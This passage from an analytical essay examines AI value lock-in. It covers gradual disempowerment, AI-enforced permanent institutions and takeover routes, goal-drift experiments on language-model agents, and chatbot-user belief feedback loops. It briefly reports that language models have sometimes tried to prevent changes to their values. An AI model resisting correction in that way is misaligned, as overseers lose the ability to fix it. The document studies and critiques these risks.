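The argument's weak point is its assumption that *p* is fixed. States have existed for roughly 5,000 years, so if *p* had been 0.1% a year all along, the world would almost certainly have entered a stable state by now. The probability must have been much lower in the past, and the argument works only if AGI or something else raises it. The probability could also fall. If *p* were 0.1% a year for a century and then halved every century, the chance of ever entering a stable state would be only about 18%.

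Finnveden and colleagues answer the second possibility by arguing that if many stable states are fairly likely today, and the world reaches a condition in which all of them are permanently very unlikely, then something has already stabilised. A civilisation that could be relied on never to settle would have at least that one lasting feature. This is a fair reply, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it first sounds, because they claim only that society will probably stabilise "some" features of itself, which needn't include its values. The formula also doesn't distinguish accidents from plans, since a dictator's success would count as entering a stable state too.

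### Losing influence with nobody in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes in much more detail how something irreversible could happen without a controlling actor. Its starting point is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Workers have money to spend because employers need their labour. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

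If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence ends. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to please its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues do now. A government with automated forces no longer has to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse orders. All this can happen even if each AI system does what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

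Attempts to fix one system may weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people can afford to live, but the state gains economic leverage over them just as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

Gradual disempowerment would permanently end human control, which would count as lock-in of an important feature of the future under the definition in "AGI and Lock-in", but it wouldn't by itself make values permanent. Global value lock-in also requires the values of the powerful to stay within a narrow set, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something closer to the opposite. They think AI could greatly accelerate cultural evolution, producing more extreme ideologies and wearing away customs that took centuries to form. In the past, an ideology that destroyed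 its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves wouldn't have this limit. Other forces may slow this change, such as the "trust trap" in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), where users rely so much on a well-matched assistant that it holds them to their old preferences. For values to become permanent, the AI-run world would have to settle down later, perhaps under the four conditions for default stability.

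In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that disempowerment would proceed so smoothly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that would restrain it. He argues that people who saw their work and votes losing value would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, so events might change course or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they mostly discuss why it might fail. They say that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that countries which held back might fall behind those which didn't. They also propose remedies, such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as the default. It is less reassuring about lock-in in general, because a serious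 conflict over AI could end with a winner strong enough to deliberately impose its values.

### Competition and the powers meant to restrain it

Hanson complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that *What We Owe the Future* conflated two very different ways for values to stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, many groups compete in a stable universe without any of them taking over, and the values that help their holders most become the most common.

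The competitive route is in tension with default stabilisation, which requires AI systems to do equally well whatever their goals. Competition can only select among values that affect success, and it changes the mix until the winners are nearly everywhere. If values don't affect success, the existing mix could last. Either process could make values permanent without a plan, but they can't both operate fully on the same values. Competition may not count as lock-in if it would lead to the same values from any starting point, because a well-informed observer could have predicted them and there was no uncertainty to remove. It becomes lock-in when early accidents affect which values win.

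MacAskill's book recommended restraining competition. He wanted norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Ideally, he also wanted a "long reflection", a safe period of perhaps many centuries in which people work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He recognised that this creates a "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

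Hanson thought MacAskill had missed the main danger. A central power able to limit competition between nations, or to keep the world from changing while people reflect, would be well placed to fix values by the takeover route. Competition might make values converge in the long run, but Hanson guessed that they would converge much faster if central bodies regulated competition. He suspected that many people favour such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that these would lose. Even if his guess about the speed is wrong, the danger remains, because a power strong enough to stop everyone else from closing off future options can also close them off itself.

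Finnveden and colleagues are more hopeful about this kind of stability. They think an institution that could be changed only in a few approved ways, such as by democratic voting or moral reflection, could be good, and they suggest some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently. But they acknowledge that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values. For example, AI systems that protected elections would be much like those that protected a dictator, apart from their goals.

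Even founders who sincerely want to keep the future open could create an institution that closes it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that wants to keep its power, do what the population wishes, and avoid interfering with people's beliefs or the technologies that influence them. If a new technology would lead the population to want a different institution, the existing one can't meet all three goals. If it puts its own power first, it must either override the population's wishes or start managing people's beliefs.

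## What past regimes and present AI systems show

Rulers tried to make their values permanent long before AI existed. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and tried to erase other gods' names. His building projects had titles such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion and tore down much of what he had built. Nazi Germany, the "Thousand-Year Reich", lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues mention both as signs that some leaders have wanted lasting influence, and suggest that Akhenaten might have saved his reforms if he could have enforced stability.

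### Why regimes have changed

"AGI and Lock-in" lists four things that have destabilised governments, and argues that each could matter much less in future.

Foreign intervention ended both the Reich and the Aztec empire, which fell to Spanish conquistadors and their native allies after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders to conquer or pressure it. Finnveden and colleagues add that such a government has only recently become technologically feasible, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

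AGI deals with ageing and death more directly. AI systems don't age, and an institution that keeps copies of them in many places wouldn't lose them to an accident or assassination. New technology, the third cause, can favour new values or help them spread, as the printing press helped Protestantism spread. New technologies would stop appearing at technological maturity, which AGI could bring closer. The last cause is internal rebellion, which becomes much harder once loyal AI systems do the work that soldiers and officials might refuse to do.

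Finnveden and colleagues say the list may be incomplete. It supports their argument that past instability isn't strong evidence against future stability, but it doesn't rule out other causes of collapse. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in ten million. If a fifth cause destroyed a stable government once every 100,000 years, historians would have little chance of finding it, because every government they can study fell to something more common first.

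Karnofsky had drawn up a similar list in 2021, in the Cold Takes post where he called lock-in a weak point in his argument. He thought technology could greatly weaken most causes of change, including natural events and governments' limited ability to monitor their people. Even the wish to improve society might fade as there was less left to improve. His example was a virtual world of digital people that would reset whenever some key feature changed.

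He was much less sure about competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad. He thought one country might end this competition by developing advanced AI a few months before the others and gaining the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The major powers might also divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might turn out to be easy to defend. Otherwise, competition might fill the galaxy with whichever beings were most productive and aggressive, or events might stay unpredictable.

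"AGI and Lock-in" covers changes from inside an institution in far more detail than Karnofsky did. But it mostly assumes that competition is already over, because the institution it considers either dominates the world or has the support of most of the world's powers. Karnofsky's main doubt therefore applies to the paper too.

### What changes when a ruler dies

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In the extracts he published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan concludes that totalitarian regimes need successors who believe in the system, but that as long as freer countries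 exist, the regimes must let potential successors learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the successors see there demoralises them. He therefore considers technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government especially dangerous.

In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan went further and said that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted Communists such as Gorbachev took over. He made the untestable claim that Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have murdered a few million people and would still be in power.

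Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power for only about four more years, on top of an average of roughly 12. He used a database of political leaders to model how a ruler's age affects the risk of losing power. Most dictators lose power to rivals around them before old age can remove them. When Finnveden and colleagues cited the analysis in 2022, it was unpublished, and they could cite only Sandberg's comments in an interview.

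*When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, also gives reason to doubt that a ruler's death changes much. Eleven of the world's 55 dictators were then at least 69, and the article predicted that their systems would probably outlive them. Michigan State University's summary, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), explains that a dictator who dies in office has usually kept the loyalty of his followers. They want to keep their privileges, so they have a strong incentive to agree on a successor.

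These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sandberg estimated how long rulers stay in power, and the *Journal of Democracy* article is about whether regimes outlast their rulers. Caplan is interested in what the regimes do afterwards. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but their policies changed a great deal. Caplan's question is the relevant one for value lock-in, though two countries are very little evidence for a general rule.

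We also can't learn much about the most extreme rulers from Sandberg's average. Suppose one dictator in a hundred controlled his country so securely that he could have ruled for a thousand years if he had lived that long. He would still have died after a few decades, so his record would look much the same as that of a dictator who was about to lose power. One such ruler would be enough to cause lock-in if he controlled enough of the world.

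Past data may also underestimate the role of ageing today. According to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. Better medicine could explain this, but dictators may also have become better at holding on to power. If they have, rivals now remove fewer of them, and an end to ageing would add more years to their rule than it would have in the past.

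### Organisations and software that outlive people

A ruler who never died might still change his mind. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle last forever, yet their values often change greatly. He says that software doesn't die either, but its values often change too, and it "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that AGI will, as some people expect, keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't affect.

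The example of firms seems the easier one to answer. A firm changes partly because its founders leave and new people arrive with other ideas, and nobody can bring the founders back to ask what they meant. An institution that stored its original AGI could bring it back and ask. Firms also change because a competitor would ruin them if they didn't. Resets don't remove that pressure, so the answer works only for an institution with no serious rivals.

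An old program can stop working even if none of its bits have changed. Usually the hardware, file formats and other programs around it have changed, and somebody has to rewrite it. A stored AGI could have the same problem. It might remain a perfect copy and still misjudge a world full of things it had never encountered, and every update to help it understand that world could shift its values. Supervision and repeated testing would reduce that risk, but only stagnation would largely remove it. Hanson's objection therefore suggests that lock-in would be hard to maintain for any institution that wants to keep developing, but it doesn't show that lock-in is infeasible.

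### Whether AI agents keep the goals people give them

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems stick to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to switch.

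The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They measured how far the share of its budget that each model invested in line with its goal fell when the model was put under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers used a more forceful prompt stating that this was the model's only goal.

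In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

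Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, drift mostly fell, so length alone didn't explain the drift. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random text, drift rose as the examples accumulated. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

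Newer models did better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found no drift over 30 quarters in any of the newer ones, apart from minor fluctuations. The new models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In a version of this test with a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell what they already held.

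The results depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues also asked models to run an emergency-room queue and put insured patients first, while patients died and messages urged the models to treat the sickest first. In this setting, most of the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect the models recovered because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five trials of each experiment and didn't test this explanation.

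A lasting institution should be able to handle this kind of drift relatively easily. The models' weights never changed during the experiments, so the drift came entirely from text the models had read, and restarting them without that text would have removed it. Inherited drift is a bigger problem for the plan to brief fresh copies of an original AGI and let them judge hard cases. A copy briefed with a long record of work by a system that had drifted might continue in the same direction, so the institution would have to control what the copies read as well as what it stored.

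It is also unclear whether the models' values were changing. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into these models. A model that switches from favoring insured patients to favoring the sickest may be returning to what its training taught it to care about. In that case, its assigned goal was weak and its underlying values were fairly stable. The experiments don't measure how stable trained values are, which would matter for a lasting institution. Arike and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that language models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

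*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that as models become more competent and more aware of their situation, they will become less steerable, perhaps quite suddenly, and reversing their settled preferences will take more and more retraining. It proposes statistical tests that could prove these predictions wrong. If the predictions are right, AI systems' values might become fixed without anyone intending it, and developers would have a limited time to correct mistakes.

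None of these experiments comes close to demonstrating the reliability that lock-in would need. A model with a 1% chance of failing in each run would still have about a 9% chance of getting through 240 runs without a failure, and an institution meant to last a million years would make vastly more than 240 decisions. The institution could tolerate individual failures if other systems caught them, so a more relevant experiment would test a whole arrangement of supervisors, resets and votes.

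### Chatbots that repeat their users' beliefs

Accidental lock-in requires different evidence, because nobody is trying to keep a goal fixed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied one way it might begin. Chatbots learn from what people write, people pick up beliefs from chatbots, and developers train the next chatbots on what those people write. Users may then mistake their own opinions, repeated by a chatbot, for independent confirmation.

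Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it. The AI gives weight λ₁ to what each person believes, and each person gives weight λ₂ to what the AI reports, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Nobody corrects for the fact that the AI's answer already includes their own opinion. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is less than 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the feedback between the AI and the people grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

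The proof assumes that trust stays the same however large the group is and however wrong it becomes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give less weight to each voice in a larger crowd, and that fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems acquire independently of humans work against lock-in. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, which people can get wrong. Many disagreements about values may not have one, so for them the relevant result is that opinions converge and then stop changing.

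The researchers next simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, and gave them opinions from Reddit on four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which only summarised their own views. On all four topics their opinions converged to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some convergence is unsurprising, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The move to an extreme is more interesting, though it may partly reflect how this model summarises opinions.

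Qiu and colleagues studied real behaviour using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on those subjects fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward at all three of the model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between individual users, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

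Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An update can change how people use a chatbot without any feedback loop, for example by making it better at certain tasks. To show the whole loop, researchers would also need evidence that the new version had learned its users' opinions and passed them back to users. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

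Even if the loop were confirmed, it would fall far short of global value lock-in. Messages could become less varied one year and recover the next, and people who noticed the loop could stop trusting the system or switch to another. Ordinary users' beliefs also matter less to lock-in than the beliefs of people in power. The loop could still narrow the range of values people hold just before another development, such as the conditions for default stability, made those values difficult to change.
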